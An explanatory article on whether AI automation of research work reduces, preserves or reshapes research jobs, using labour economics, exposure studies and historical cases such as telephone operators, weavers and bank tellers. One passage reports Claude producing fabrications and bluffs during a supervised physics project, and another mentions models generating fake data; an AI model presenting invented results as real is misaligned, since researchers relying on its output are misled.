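# Automation and jobs in research work: fewer posts or new roles

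## What a tool can do to the number of research jobs

Automating research work means giving machines tasks that scientists, research assistants, technicians, data analysts and software developers used to do. These machines are now mostly large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. Economists have long studied how automation affects employment, mainly on farms and in factories, and they disagree about how it will affect laboratories. A tool that lets five people do the work of ten might eliminate five posts. It might also lower the cost of research so much that funders pay for twice as much of it, or create work that nobody had to do before. All of these effects can occur in one lab in the same year, and the change in the number of posts depends on their relative size.

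### Tasks, jobs and hires

A task is a piece of work, such as cleaning a dataset or drafting the methods section of a paper. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030 from the AI company Anthropic, sorts a nurse's tasks into those AI does not affect, those it helps with, those it takes over and those it creates. The same categories apply to a research assistant's tasks. If software takes over the data entry, the assistant still recruits the volunteers, runs the sessions and notices when volunteers misread a question.

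A job can therefore survive the loss of a task, and the work that remains may need more expertise or less. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, by Krass, summarises a paper in which the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the outcome depends on whether the machine took the expert part. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which takes training, while inventory clerks kept the counting and weighing, which takes much less. Autor and Thompson's framework predicts fewer and better-paid accounting clerks, and more and worse-paid inventory clerks, which is roughly what happened. In a lab, a postdoctoral researcher who stops formatting references keeps the harder work, while a technician who used to judge which microscope images were usable, and now only loads the slides for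 a program that judges them, keeps the easier work.

A job is lost when the employer ends it while somebody holds it. It changes when the person stays but does different tasks. An employer can also forgo a hire by not advertising when somebody leaves or a new project starts. This is easy to miss because nobody is dismissed. If two contracts end each year in a lab of ten and the lab recruits nobody, it has six people after two years.

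Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described reduced hiring but few layoffs. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, and a review from Brookings, the Washington think tank, warns that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for a hiring freeze than in admitting to having over-hired after the pandemic. Payroll records don't depend on employers' explanations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses these records and also finds that reduced hiring, rather than extra departures, is behind the weak employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, so counting only layoffs would miss most of the effect.

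### The arithmetic of a ten-person lab

The number of people a lab needs follows from an accounting identity:

workers = projects × hours per project ÷ hours per worker

The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used alone to make predictions. It is useful because any claim about AI and research jobs has to be a claim about at least one of the terms on the right.

Suppose ten people in a lab each work 1,800 hours a year and together complete five projects, spending 3,600 hours on each. If a tool halves that to 1,800 hours, five projects a year need five people, ten need ten, and fourteen need fourteen. But somebody has to check what the tool produced. If checking takes 360 hours per project, an invented figure, the total rises to 2,160 hours per project.

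| Projects a year | People needed, no checking | People needed, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 14 | 14 | 16.8 |

In a survey of more than 600 scientists, respondents reported spending substantial time verifying AI output (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). At Anthropic, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything produced by their AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own). Employees there have instead started building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes work.

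The table contains the three effects that the whole argument is about. The displacement effect is the labour demand lost because a machine now does a task that people did: at a constant five projects, it removes five of the ten people. The scale effect is the labour demand gained because cheaper output leads somebody to buy or fund more of it. Going from five projects to ten adds five people, and going to fourteen adds nine. The new-task effect is the labour demand gained because work appears that did not exist before. Here that is the checking, which adds one person at five projects, two at ten and nearly three at fourteen. A lab that ends the year with ten projects and careful checking has gone 10 − 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. (The split depends on the order of counting. Add the extra projects first, at the old 3,600 hours each, and the scale effect is ten people and the displacement effect also ten.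 The total does not change.)

The vocabulary comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which calls the new-task effect "reinstatement" and uses "productivity effect" for the scale effect in the lab example. *Automation and New Tasks* tracks the wage bill, which equals the value an industry adds times the share of it that goes to labour. Automation raises the value added but lowers labour's share, so the wage bill can rise or fall. In the model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, because firms adopt them where people have an advantage and output rises as a result. Checking a tool's output is a less clear case. It employs people, but it also makes each project more expensive than it would be with a reliable tool, so some of the extra projects may never find funding.

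Hours per worker can change too. The lab could keep all ten people on five projects if each of them worked 900 hours a year. Or the hours per project could rise again because people use the time they save to run control experiments they used to skip. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed report saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research, which could mean more projects or better ones.

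### Why a productivity figure leaves the sign open

Suppose a trial shows that a tool doubles the research a lab completes per hour of work. If checking is left out, this doubling applies in every row of the table, but the number of jobs falls by half in the first row, stays the same in the second, and rises by 40 percent in the third.

The productivity figure does give a break-even point. If a tool cuts the hours per project by a share *s*, the number of projects has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep employment level. A saving of 20 percent requires 25 percent more projects, a saving of 50 percent requires twice as many, and a saving of 90 percent requires ten times as many, which would be a lot for grant agencies to fund. Time spent on checking lowers the break-even point. In the lab above, it takes eight and a third projects to occupy ten people with checking and ten projects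 without it. The actual growth in projects depends mostly on how much more research people outside the lab want when its price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that higher worker productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation.

The hours a tool saves are also a poor guide to how much it lowers the price of a project. Suppose the lab pays $50 an hour and has no other costs, so a project costs $180,000 and the yearly budget is $900,000. If the tool is free, a project now costs $90,000, the same budget buys ten projects, and all ten people stay. If the tool costs $80,000 per project in licences and computing, a project costs $170,000, the budget buys just over five, and the lab needs about five people. The tool saves the same number of hours per project in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo call tools of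 the second sort "so-so technologies" and regard them as a bigger threat to employment than brilliant ones, because they displace people without making output much cheaper. The threat is greatest where the people replaced were low-paid, which in research suggests graduate assistants before senior engineers.

### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Nobody has a record of hours per project for every occupation before and after AI, so researchers use a stand-in called AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or people already use it for. One way to estimate exposure is to rate individual tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations task by task. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality.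 A task scores E1 if a chatbot alone could do that, E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would be enough.

There are then three ways to add up the scores for an occupation's tasks. The cautious sum counts only E1 tasks, the generous one counts E1 and E2 tasks in full, and the middle one, which most later work uses, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight. For example, a data analyst might have ten equally important tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0. The analyst's exposure would be 20 percent on the cautious measure, 40 on the middle one and 60 on the generous one. Across all occupations, the human raters' averages were 14, 30 and 46 percent, so the choice of sum alone can triple the estimate.

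These ratings are guesses made in 2023 by people who knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The ratings were higher for jobs that rely on programming and writing, and lower for jobs that rely on science and critical thinking. Three years later, Codreanu and colleagues analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do. Ratings of what AI could do for a job can be poor predictors of who will use it, and they can also go out of date.

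Usage logs are the other main source. AI companies classify conversations by the O\*NET task they resemble and count them. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) does this for research, using 207,000 sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7 percent of the sessions but an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' working time. The identity uses a task's share of working time, which can differ from its share of the logs. Even if AI did all the data analysis, hours per project would fall by 27.6 percent, and the number of projects would have to rise by 38 percent to keep everyone employed.

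Logs can also hint at whether the tool substitutes for people, which lowers the need for their work, or complements them, which raises it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorts conversations with Claude by how the user behaves. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or only pastes error messages back until the code runs. It counts as augmentation, meaning help to the worker, if the user refines a draft over several rounds, asks for an explanation or has the model check finished work. The paper classed 43 percent of conversations as automation and 57 percent as augmentation.

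To label a whole task, researchers add up the shares of conversations classed as augmentation and automation and use the larger total. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels using statistics to quantify risk as "augmentation" because 57 percent of conversations were augmentation and 36 percent automation, with the rest filtered out. Another task in the same table gets the same label with 48.2 percent augmentation and 47.9 percent automation, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

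The labels also depend on which product is studied. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation dominant in 47 percent of tasks on Claude's chat site, but in 97 percent of tasks where businesses had built Claude into their own software. The product matters even for identical work. Anthropic (2026) reports that a typical chat that ends in a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the typical session in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, takes a single human prompt. Logs also miss work done outside the tool, so a scientist who copies out an analysis and spends the afternoon correcting it appears in the data to have delegated the whole task.

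Exposure is at best a rough estimate of one term in the identity, hours per project. Cutting a task's time by 95 percent scores the same as cutting it by 50 percent, while a 40 percent saving scores nothing. The ratings also don't weight tasks by the hours they take. Exposure does not show how many projects funders will want, and it shows hardly anything about checking. It also misses new occupations, because the task lists cover only existing ones. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. The task lists may also miss the tacit parts of a job, or the step that everything else waits for (a bottleneck task). For example, a project whose cell cultures take six weeks to grow cannot finish in three, even if the statistics are instant.

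Linking exposure to AI with changes in employment is also difficult. Brookings notes that exposed occupations differ from others in how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic and how easily people can do them from home, and either difference could change employment even if AI had no effect.

### Three views

Some people expect research to need fewer researchers. They think tools will take over tasks faster than funders add projects, and that overseeing the tools will employ only a few of the people displaced.

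Others expect research jobs to increase as research gets cheaper. Governments, companies and universities have more questions than they can afford to pursue, and on this view a lower price will lead them to fund enough extra projects to raise the total hours researchers work.

Others think the number of research jobs matters less than what the jobs involve, because new roles will replace old tasks. They expect researchers to spend less time producing analyses and code and more time choosing problems, directing AI systems and judging results, and they think this work will keep researchers employed.

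## The case that fewer researchers will be needed

Few people who expect AI to shrink the research workforce spell out the full argument, but it needs four premises. First, much research labour, such as coding, data cleaning, literature search and routine modelling, can be specified well enough for software to do it. Second, AI now does this work faster and more cheaply than junior staff. Third, funders and firms want a limited amount of research. Fourth, the new tasks that AI creates will be too few to make up for the lost work, or machines will do those too.

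If all four are true, fewer jobs follow by arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of a project's hours that AI takes over, *v* the time people spend checking its output as a fraction of those hours, and *G* the number of projects as a multiple of the old number. If people work the same hours as before,

people needed after ÷ people needed before = *G* × (1 − *c* + *cv*)

For the ten-person lab with checking, *c* was 0.5 and *v* was 0.2, so the ratio is 0.6 if the number of projects stays at five. Codifiable work makes *c* large, a tool that beats junior staff keeps *v* small, and limited demand holds *G* near 1. With few new tasks for people, nothing else adds hours back.

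The effect on jobs depends heavily on the kind of research. If AI took over 80 percent of the hours in a group that only analyses data, and checking its work took a tenth as long, each project would need 28 percent of the original hours. The group would have to run 3.6 times as many projects to keep everybody. In a lab that spends most of its time at the bench, AI might do only 20 percent of the work, and with the same rate of checking, 22 percent more projects would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why the case is easiest to make for computational work.

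### Codifiable work and the junior researcher

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, divides a team's work into judgment and execution. A principal investigator sets the direction and evaluates the results, while other researchers run experiments, write code, collect data and develop proofs. AI performs a growing set of the codifiable execution tasks, and most junior people work in execution. Fourie accepts this but does not conclude that fewer researchers will be needed, because the same tools let a laboratory take on more work.

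Astrophysics shows how a field can become codifiable before anybody thinks of automating it. A European defence contractor built, launched and operated Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping spacecraft, and astronomers receive its data already calibrated. In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), David Hogg, a computational astrophysicist at New York University, writes that a data scientist who has taken one astronomy class might be better prepared to analyse the Gaia data than an astronomer who has taken one data science class. Astronomers, including Hogg, standardised their data for good reasons, such as letting anybody use it. But this also turned a large part of the field into data science, which language models can do. Hogg adds that plenty of astrophysics is something else. A student at a small observatory, for example, has to judge the conditions and rearrange the night's schedule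 when the weather turns.

For its February 2026 feature *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, *Nature* spoke to more than four dozen researchers in universities and industry who use AI. Many said it is already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis, jobs that often go to graduate students, postdocs and people without graduate training. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said some basic jobs, such as those in computer modelling, are already becoming obsolete because "AI is doing this much better than entry-level scientists".

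*AI浪潮下,哪些科研岗位会受到冲击* ("Which research posts will the AI wave hit?"; Liu, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives a fuller account of the interviews. Some academic labs used to employ programmers to write research software, a job that Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, considers obsolete. Another computational biologist, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that five years ago she would have hired a research programmer for a new lab as a matter of course, but now she may not need one. Most interviewees thought laboratory technicians and senior scientists who run whole projects were safe for now.

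In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz of supervising its Claude model through a research project. Sokol (2026) reports in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature for *Science*, that Claude produced a publishable paper in two weeks, and that Schwartz estimated the work would normally take a year. He put the model at the level of a second-year graduate student and thought it might match a postdoc within twelve months. He also had to watch it closely to catch its fabrications and bluffs. If he did nothing else for those two weeks, and a professor's week costs as much as five of a student's, the supervision cost as much as ten weeks of a student's time, compared with the fifty-two weeks a student would have needed. One project, chosen by an expert who knew what the answer should look like, can't establish what checking costs in general, but it does show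 that checking can be cheap.

AI models also fail at some research problems. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that restated existing ideas, and Garraffo told Sokol the models "failed miserably". This failure counts less against the argument because Garraffo had no exact solution herself, and the premise concerns routine work that junior researchers can do. ChatGPT also took only a few minutes to solve a data-fitting problem that her colleague Alyssa Goodman's group had been unable to solve for years.

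Small faults in ordinary work matter more. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) describes a course at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025 where PhD students used language models to develop and complete research projects. It lists the models' known faults, including fake data, subtly inaccurate code and a lack of scientific "taste", the judgment to pick problems that are interesting and tractable. Models have improved a great deal since then, but subtle errors still take up time because somebody has to check for them even when there are none.

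Usage data give a rough idea of how often scientists go back to the model. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. (OpenAI employs or pays Liao and Shan, and Chatterji is listed under both OpenAI and Duke University.) Follow-up messages don't record how long scientists spent reading the answers, so *v* can't be calculated from this figure. Reading and writing also made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, whereas Nature's interviewees saw the losses in coding and analysis. Some coding and analysis may go through other tools.

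### How much research anybody wants

Hardly anyone openly defends the premise that demand is limited, but it is implicit in remarks like the Wisconsin biologist's, which assume that a lab needs a fixed amount of code. If cheap code made her want ten times as much, she might still hire a programmer to maintain it. Nanshu Lu, a materials engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Nature* that her team has become more cautious about taking on graduate assistants and postdocs, partly because funding is uncertain and partly because AI can share the work. Both factors reduce hiring, and an interview can't show how much each contributes. A fixed budget doesn't prove the premise either, since a lab can spend what it saves on more people.

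The premise that demand for research is limited looks stronger in astrophysics, where the fears of 2026 ran highest. Sokol points out that astrophysics promises few economic applications and saves few lives, so no industry would buy more of it if the price fell. The world's few thousand astrophysicists can read only so many papers. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular and that reviewers are harder to find.

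Hogg considers the extreme case, in which astronomers let machines do research without restriction, a policy he calls "let-them-cook". They would then face more papers than anybody could read. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his fear as the "death" of astrophysics as a human activity, because people could not coexist with systems that might eventually write papers at millions of times the human rate. Hogg argues just as hard against a ban, which he thinks would take an impossible amount of policing.

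A talk at New York University in September 2025 prompted Hogg to start writing. The speaker ran an AI agent called Denario, which produced whole papers on the screen behind him, and told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needs graduate students any more. Matthew Daunt, a doctoral student in the audience, thought that even the best of the papers didn't look very useful. He told Hogg "I'm not cattle" at a meeting straight after the talk.

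Hogg answers the speaker by arguing that a research group should employ a graduate student only if the student benefits from the work, and never merely because the work needs doing. If universities acted on this, the number of doctoral posts would depend on how many people they wanted to train, and faster analysis would not change it. But Hogg also says that research grants currently pay for students, and that the proposals promise results from them. As long as this is so, doctoral posts are partly jobs, and a funder can ask why it should pay for a student to do work that a subscription tool can do.

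Some people who see junior roles disappearing also think it's a mistake. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Nature* that labs can now get more output for less money, but that doing so may interrupt the supply of trained scientists. That would leave fewer senior researchers some years later, even if demand for them held up.

### Whether the new work will go to people

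Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told *Nature* that AI will first affect jobs made up of purely cognitive tasks, and that senior research posts are also vulnerable if they are mainly cognitive. He expected the effects to reach mathematicians in 2027, which some mathematicians dispute. Most of the new work that people hope for is cognitive too, so by Korinek's reasoning, choosing problems, directing AI systems and checking their output would all be exposed. Hogg reports early signs of this, including a conference where machines write all the papers and do all the refereeing.

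Most of the scientists *Nature* interviewed disagreed with him and thought AI still could not judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Jonathan Oppenheim, a quantum physicist at University College London, often has AI act as a peer reviewer and finds its criticisms useful, but he said it does not come up with truly new insights. Karu Sankaralingam, a computer scientist at Wisconsin–Madison, thought people would still have to write the prompts and spot the inventions. These opinions were about the models of early 2026, and prompting in particular is a weak basis for a career.

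There is better evidence that new work exists now. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI speeds up the early stages of a project and moves the delay to later ones. In fields where testing a hypothesis means growing cells or running an instrument, people are needed to work through that backlog. The backlog is also some evidence against limited demand, since scientists plainly want to do more research, but a list of hypotheses doesn't pay salaries. The premise that machines will take over the checking and testing as well has the least evidence, because it is a forecast about tasks that barely exist yet.

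### Expectations and headcounts

Nature's interviews show how much demand researchers perceive. The journal spoke to people who already use AI, and it did not count posts. A lab head who decides against hiring a programmer may spend the money on a postdoc, and the interview would not show it. The feature's only count is the membership of the American Translators Association's science and technology division, which fell by 26 percent in less than two and a half years. People leave associations for many reasons, but one translator in North Carolina who used to work on clinical trial documents now interprets between doctors and patients. Translating documents is also much closer to a single task than most research jobs are. Payroll records are stronger evidence, and the best ones cover software developers.

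Predictions that jobs will disappear because their tasks can be codified have often been wrong. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and colleagues (2026) conclude that exposure to AI and automation does not automatically lead to job loss, at least in the short run. They interpret exposure as a sign that an occupation will be reorganised.

Automation can have very different effects on jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175 percent while their wages fell by 13 percent. Roughly speaking, the accounting clerks lost their routine work and kept the work that required judgment. Scientists are often reassured that AI will change their work in the same way, but that could also mean fewer research jobs.

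Employers in one research-heavy industry have become less sure that AI will cut jobs. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, surveyed 91 senior leaders of pharmaceutical, biotechnology and medical device companies in 21 countries between August and September 2026. According to Laboratory News' *Life sciences leaders less certain AI will cause net job losses* (2026), 26 percent expected AI to cause net job losses, down from 53 percent in 2024. But the share who thought it was too early to tell rose from 1 percent to 21 percent, so much of the drop may come from leaders becoming unsure. Excluding the undecided, the share expecting net losses still fell from 54 percent to 33 percent.

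The survey is small, and 26 percent of its 91 respondents is about 24 people. They were answering about jobs in general rather than research posts. The company that ran the survey sells AI services, so it has an interest in customers not worrying about AI. The leaders were also making predictions, as they did in 2024, and nobody has checked the 2024 predictions against their payrolls.

### The telephone operators

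The best-documented case of what happens after a machine takes over a job is that of telephone operators. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the differences in timing between cities to measure the effect.

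Feigenbaum and Gross's main sample is 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Similar towns often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women's employment before and after the switch with employment in cities that hadn't switched, after confirming that the two groups of cities had been on similar paths. They also traced individual operators from one census to the next, using family-tree records to follow women whose surnames changed when they married, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

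The switch cut the number of young operators by 50 to 80 percent, immediately and permanently. Ten years later, women who had already been in the job were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them and other employers had hired 33, many after a period without work and at lower pay.

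Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other jobs grew, including secretarial work, which paid about the same, and restaurant work, which paid less. Most of the secretarial growth came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. The employment estimate is imprecise, though. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the estimated change in their overall employment rate was +0.03, with a standard error of 0.43. The 95 percent range therefore runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, which is just wide enough to include the loss of all of those jobs. The growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. Still, the youngest women ended up in slightly lower-paying work on average.

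The study of telephone operators supports the pessimistic case for people who already hold the jobs, but not for later cohorts, who found work outside the telephone exchange. The operators' jobs never came back, however. If research programming goes the same way, students who would have become research programmers will probably find other work, but it may not be in research.

The comparison is also rough because an operator's job was nearly all one task, so a machine could replace the whole job, while a research assistant has other things to do. AT&T tended to raise its charges after a switch, so cheaper calls can't explain the recovery. A tool that makes research much cheaper could therefore do more for employment than the dial telephone did. But the recovery depended on local conditions, and employment of young women did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest.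 The closest parallel in research is a funding squeeze. Sokol describes one in American astronomy, where young scientists face sharp cuts to science budgets just as the tools arrive.

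## The case that cheaper research employs more researchers

Cheaper research can create more research posts, even though each project takes fewer people, if the lower price leads funders to commission enough extra projects. If each project needs half as many people, for example, the number of posts rises only if funders commission more than twice as many projects. Those who expect fewer posts assume that funders want only a limited amount of research. In some industries, demand grew enough to add jobs for decades, but eventually it no longer did.

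### How strongly demand has to respond

Suppose researchers' time is the only cost of a project. A tool that halves the hours then also halves the price. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by one percent. If *e* stays the same all the way down, halving the price multiplies the number of projects by 2^e. Each project now takes half the hours, so the number of researchers changes by a factor of

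2^e × ½ = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity *e* | Projects | Researchers | A ten-person lab becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 7 people |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 10 people |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 20 people |

The lab that went from five projects to fourteen had an elasticity of about 1.5. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school who has done much of the historical work on this question, derives the same condition for a whole industry in *AI and Jobs* (2018). When output per worker rises by one percent, employment changes by *e* − 1 percent, where *e* is the elasticity.

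If salaries are the only cost, the number of researchers equals total spending on research divided by the average salary. So employment rises only if funders spend more in total after research gets cheaper, which is what an elasticity above 1 means.

Most labs also pay for things other than people, which makes the condition harder to meet. If a lab spends 60 percent of its money on salaries and 40 percent on reagents and instruments, a tool that halves the hours a project takes lowers its price by only 30 percent. The lab still needs twice as many projects to keep all its staff, so the elasticity would have to be about 1.9.

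Economists named the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, summarises his claim that more efficient steam engines made coal-powered energy cheaper, and people used more of it. In research, the equivalent of coal is researchers' hours, and the paradox occurs if the elasticity of demand, *e*, is above 1, which is not guaranteed.

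The case also depends on people remaining necessary. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the paradox to raise demand for an occupation: demand for its work has to be price-elastic, and employers have to find it hard to replace its workers with technology. The formula above assumes the second condition, because it assigns all the remaining hours to people.

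*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers for the same positions as people. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4, and by 0.3 points when it is 8, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, but when demand is very elastic, firms grow enough to take on AI workers without replacing people. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't predict what will happen to real jobs, but they show that an elasticity slightly above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs if AI can fill some of the new posts.

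### Cloth, steel and cars

Weaving is the best-known example of automation that added jobs. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weaving jobs increased. In US cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Setting aside trade and changes in working hours, this implies about three times as many workers.

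The growth did not last. The United States had more than 300,000 production workers making broadwoven textiles in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel fell from more than 500,000 production workers to 100,000 over the same period. Foreign competition explains some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

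Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Somebody who owns one set of clothes will pay a lot for a second, but will only buy cloth curtains if cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut brings in many new purchases. Once the price is low, people already have most of the cloth they want, and a further cut sells little more. Bessen fitted this model to long data series on consumption per person and estimated the elasticity of demand at both ends of each series.

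| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model tracks employment well over long periods, except during the Great Depression, the Second World War and the years when imports took over much of the market. But it is simple and leaves out close substitutes and new products.

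The same thing could happen to research. Suppose a funder has 320 possible projects, with values spread evenly between nothing and $400,000, and pays for every project that is worth more than it costs. A project takes three people a year at $100,000 each. Then a series of tools halves the hours, and halves them again:

| Price of a project | Projects funded | Researchers per project | Researchers employed |
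|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| $150,000 | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| $75,000 | 260 | 0.75 | 195 |
| $37,500 | 290 | 0.375 | 109 |

The first halving adds 60 jobs and the second removes 105. These numbers are invented, but employment will rise and fall in a similar way whenever a funder starts with many projects it cannot afford and gradually runs out of them. Even if AI has increased research employment so far, the next improvement may therefore reduce it.

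Bessen points out that as long as demand is elastic, faster technical progress creates jobs faster. It also uses up the unmet demand sooner. Employment in the old industries grew for many decades partly because prices took that long to fall. If a research tool cut costs by 90 percent in five years, research jobs could grow and then decline within one career.

Bessen limited his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2018, and to technology that automates only part of a job. If a machine does the whole job, extra demand creates no work for people. He had good historical grounds for expecting partial automation. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But he also relied on AI failing "miserably" at many things people do, and models now do a lot of what they could not do in 2018.

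### The bank tellers

Optimists about AI and jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of tellers' routine work, such as paying out cash and taking deposits, and banks installed them rapidly from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent more time selling financial products and getting to know customers.

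The teller example is weaker than it often sounds. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54 percent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. A 43 percent increase leaves about 7 percent fewer tellers, so on these figures demand made up for most of the displacement. Bessen's chart shows no fall in teller jobs nationwide as cash machines spread, and population growth and other markets may explain the difference. Either way, teller employment held roughly steady, while employment in weaving grew.

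Bank teller employment held up for a long time and then fell. The United States had about 608,000 tellers in 2006 and 560,000 in 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

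In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026) attributes the decline in bank branch use to mobile banking. Cash machines automated one task inside the branch, while mobile banking made the trip to the branch unnecessary. The share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Schickling, chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, thinks today's language models are closer to the cash machine. In research, a program that cleans data would resemble the cash machine, because the lab still has to design the study and interpret the results. A system that answered a client's question without any study would resemble mobile banking.

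Fortune (2026) draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same history. It argues that the Jevons paradox holds when a cheaper input unlocks unmet demand, and asks whether cheaper legal memos and financial models will do that. Accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. Total research spending could likewise rise while research programmers lose their jobs.

### Why research may be far from saturation

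Cloth has a limited number of uses, but research questions may not run out. Nobody knows how to cure most neurodegenerative diseases, for example, and each answer tends to raise new questions. In the invented example above, new projects would keep joining the funder's list as old ones finish. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology serves large unmet needs and has many different uses, which describes research fairly well. Scientists' growing backlog of untested hypotheses is also consistent with large unmet needs.

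Economists also generally find that research and development benefits society far more than it benefits whoever pays for it, because other people copy and build on the results. If so, many projects that nobody funds today would be worth their cost to society even at today's prices. That doesn't mean anybody will pay for them. Funders have had this evidence for decades and have left those projects unfunded, and whatever stopped them may still stop them when projects cost half as much.

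Another argument is that discoveries are getting harder to make. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Benjamin Jones (2009) argued that a growing "burden of knowledge" makes each generation learn more before it can add anything, so people specialise and work in larger teams. On this view, AI may only slow the growth in the number of researchers each discovery takes, and steady progress would need all the researchers a society has.

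Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, that other economists dispute the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues report. Some think the measurements are flawed, and others that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their finding concerns the hours a discovery takes and doesn't show how funders respond to price. The finding could also count against those who expect cheaper research to employ more researchers, because if AI makes existing knowledge easier to absorb, smaller teams could do work that used to need large ones.

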